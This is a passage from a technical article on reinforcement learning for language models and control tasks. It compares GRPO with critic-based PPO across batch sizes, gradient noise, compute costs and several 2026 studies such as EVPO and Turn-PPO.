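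$$V \le CH \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu \le \frac{CH}{\|g\|^2} - 1.$$

As long as the true gradient doesn't shrink, the noise scale can grow at most in proportion to episode length. An episode ten times as long might then need a batch up to ten times as large to estimate the gradient's direction as accurately. This limit applies to the policy gradient without a group baseline or a critic.

Wei and colleagues measured the actual noise scale of GRPO in the control tasks.

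| Actions per episode | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

Episodes 40 times as long had noise scales 41 and 28 times as large. But the noise scale did not grow in proportion to episode length, since most of the increase in Pendulum, and nearly half of it in HalfCheetah, came as episodes lengthened from 5 to 25 actions. In HalfCheetah, the variance without a baseline was only about 2% of the bound $CH$. The bound gives a reason to expect more noise in longer tasks, but a developer can't use it to choose a batch size.

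Wei and colleagues tested the cosine formula by estimating the true gradient at each checkpoint from about two million episodes, then measuring $c$ and $\nu$ from batches of 65,536. The formula accurately predicted the cosines for smaller batches, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO in HalfCheetah, and it had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, PPO was worse on both measures, so GRPO should have had the more accurate gradient at every batch size.

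### Results on the control tasks

The table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO led or tied with PPO. Wei and colleagues count a difference as a lead if it is more than twice its standard error.

| Task and actions | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
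| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO always ahead at largest batch |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO ahead at largest batch | PPO ahead at largest batch |

The pattern mostly matches the theory, with crossovers coming later for longer episodes and lighter bootstrapping. The last row is harder to explain, because at a noise scale of about 4,000 and a batch size of 65,536, GRPO's gradient should have a cosine of 0.97 with the true gradient, which leaves little room for a critic to improve it. PPO's lead there probably comes from something other than the accuracy of a single gradient, such as a different path through training.

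Turning bootstrapping off by setting $\lambda = 1$ made almost no difference to PPO. At every batch size, its score was within 0.004 of the score with $\alpha = 1.5$, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the critic helped here only as a baseline that changes during the episode. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on long mathematical reasoning, however, $\lambda = 1$ lowered the score by 12 points.

### Results with language models

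The table gives average test scores in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks and two benchmarks for terminal agents.

| Setting | Batch | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
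| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Agents | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best critic led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. Few developers would train with such small batches, which especially disadvantage GRPO because it had to use groups of two and four. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO tied with the lightly bootstrapped critics and beat the heavily bootstrapped one. For agents, critics led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes that developers use, but the lead disappeared at 2,048.

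The critic takes extra compute, which changes the comparison. Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time that an efficient implementation of each run would need. For agents, PPO with 128 episodes per batch did about as well as GRPO with 512 and needed 91 H100 GPU-hours instead of 342. These figures leave out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO agent runs shared. Even with all 50 hours added to a single run, PPO would need less than half as much compute as GRPO. At 2,048 episodes, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 responses per batch had the highest average score of all the runs and used less compute than any run with larger batches.

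The agent results rest on one training seed. Their standard errors, mostly below one point, come from repeating the test and not the training, so they understate the uncertainty about a 5.9-point lead. Wei and colleagues also used only one starting model in each language setting, and they tested the explanation based on alignment and noise only in the control tasks. The agents' critic could see the grading tests. In mathematics, results on the test benchmarks with a critic that had no hidden information were within 0.3 points of those with one that did, but Wei and colleagues did not make this comparison for agents.

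### Small batches or few samples

Each mathematics run made 800 updates regardless of batch size, so a run with batches of 4 learned from 3,200 responses and one with batches of 4,096 learned from 3.3 million. Critics may have done better at small batch sizes because the batches were small or because the runs had so little total data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A model trained with small batches can often learn as much from a given number of responses as one trained with large batches. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on fixed hardware, using GRPO with groups of eight. They increased the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and measured how many responses and hours the model needed to reach 77% on AIME problems.

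| Prompts per update | Learning rate (millionths) | Responses needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.0 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 256 | 1.0 (not increased) | 205,000 | 16.9 |
| 1,024 | 2.8 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.0 | 197,000 | 14.7 |

The counts are approximate because the evaluations were far apart. Batches of up to 1,024 prompts all needed about the same number of responses. The larger ones still saved time, because the hardware generates text more efficiently when it works on many responses at once. A larger batch is faster only if this gain in throughput exceeds the increase in responses needed. Going from 128 to 2,048 prompts multiplied throughput by 1.30 and the number of responses needed by 1.60, so training took 23% longer.

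Wei and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth for the policy at every batch size. By the square-root rule, the best rate for batches of 4,096 is 32 times the best rate for batches of 4. If the rate was too high for the smallest batches, it would have hurt the noisier estimator more, and tuning the rate might have reduced PPO's lead.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested PPO on a different model and dataset. Its learning curves stayed aligned up to 2,048 responses per update, compared with 8,192 for GRPO. This is consistent with a critic lowering the noise, which should make large batches less useful, but the difference could also come from the models or the data.

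### Other direct comparisons

*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with several methods without a critic on five classical control tasks, with ten seeds each. PPO did better than the others on every task except CartPole, a short task in which the policy balances a pole on a cart. This is weak evidence about GRPO for language models, because each group mixed episodes from different starting states, which made its average closer to a batch average than to an estimate of one prompt's value. The mixing probably also explains why groups of eight did better than larger ones. PPO had further advantages, since it could update the policy mid-episode and used a different discount factor.

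In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Turn-PPO treats each of the agent's turns as a single action, so its critic makes one prediction per turn. The table gives average rewards.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, per token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
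| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

When GRPO was stable, it did as well as ordinary PPO, so the critic's main benefit was preventing training from collapsing. Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to stabilise GRPO by dropping the division by the standard deviation, dropping the drift penalty, or using more prompts with smaller groups, but training still collapsed. They attribute this to the shared advantage and its high variance. However, Hou and colleagues stopped a similar collapse with stricter clipping and no critic, so the policy update may have been at fault. Hou and colleagues also got better results from token-level advantages than from turn-level ones, the opposite of what *Turn-PPO* reports.

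Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, train a critic but use it only when it seems to help. They call the variance of the critic's error $P_A$ and the variance of the true values across states $P_B$. A constant baseline equal to the average reward has an average squared error of $P_B$, so a critic whose errors average to zero is better if $P_A < P_B$. Neither quantity is observable, but the critic's explained variance is

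$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r - \hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R},$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction and $R$ is the average variance of the reward from a given state. If $P_B = 0.06$, $R = 0.15$ and $P_A = 0.02$, this is 0.19, and EVPO uses the critic. If $P_A = 0.09$, it is −0.14, and EVPO uses the average reward of the group.

Explained variance does not measure error that is the same in every state, so the rule can choose the worse baseline. Suppose the critic is perfect except that all its predictions are 0.3 too high. Its squared error is 0.09, which is worse than the constant baseline's 0.06, but EVPO would use it because its explained variance is positive. The guarantee that EVPO never has more variance than the better baseline therefore requires a critic with no constant error. It also requires the true explained variance, but in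 practice EVPO has only an estimate from one batch.

The table gives each method's best success rate during training, in percent. FrozenLake is a grid game in which the player often slips.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

PPO did much better than GRPO on the agent tasks and matched it in mathematics, where the test had only 32 problems. EVPO did best on all four tasks, and a switching threshold of zero worked better than higher or lower ones. On Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, and pretraining the critic also helped. Pan and colleagues didn't include a pretrained critic in the main comparison, so it is unclear how much switching adds when the critic is accurate from the start. EVPO has to keep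 the critic in memory even when it isn't using it.

Critics also did better in *Odysseus* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to play a game with very long episodes. PPO with a small image-reading critic improved steadily, while four versions of GRPO were unstable and only one of them improved noticeably.

In these studies, critics helped most in long tasks with many turns and made little difference in short mathematical ones, but how much they helped on a given task varied between studies. On WebShop, PPO and GRPO were about equal in *Turn-PPO*, while PPO led by 11 points in *EVPO*. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, GRPO led by 5 points with a small model and PPO led by 3 with a larger one. Implementation and tuning seem to matter at least as much as the choice between a critic and a group.

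A developer can also combine a critic with group sampling. The method in *Trust the Critic More* (2026) samples a group of continuations from a prefix. If a continuation runs past 10,000 tokens, the critic's prediction at that point replaces the final reward. This method outperformed GRPO applied to the same kind of prefix. Averaged over 16 continuations, its scores were within 0.065 of the average final reward, while the critic's prediction at the prefix was off by 0.211. Part of that accuracy is automatic, because continuations that ended before the cutoff kept their actual rewards.

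### Choices in 2026 model reports

Several 2026 systems for long agent tasks use critics. One is GLM-5.2, the open model trained with SAO to avoid waiting for slow episodes.

*T1* (2026), a report on a terminal agent, describes a trial of GRPO before the team chose PPO with a full-size critic. The agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks after 10 training steps with GRPO and the same number after 20. The report attributes the lack of improvement to groups with identical rewards, the lack of credit for individual steps within a task, and the use of compute to repeat long tasks instead of covering more distinct ones. Twenty training steps are too few to show that GRPO would have failed, but the last reason is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that critics are worth using when episodes require a lot of compute.

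The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a more practical reason for choosing PPO. The software around a coding agent may summarise a long history or hand part of the work to a sub-agent, which splits one session into several training samples. These samples share an outcome but start from different text, so it is unclear which ones belong in a group. The report also cites the critic's ability to assign credit to individual turns, which lets training penalise a faulty tool call without penalising the whole session.

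Its remaining reason is that the critic can access hidden information, such as final rewards and test outcomes. If this information comes from the session the critic is evaluating, it depends on the agent's own actions and can bias the gradient.

Both a critic and a group estimate how hard a prompt is, the group by averaging a handful of rewards. The group's average always comes from the current policy, whereas a critic can be out of date or wrong about an unfamiliar prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues for groups by noting that a critic's estimate can be wrong, but it is mistaken in saying that a group "never estimates".
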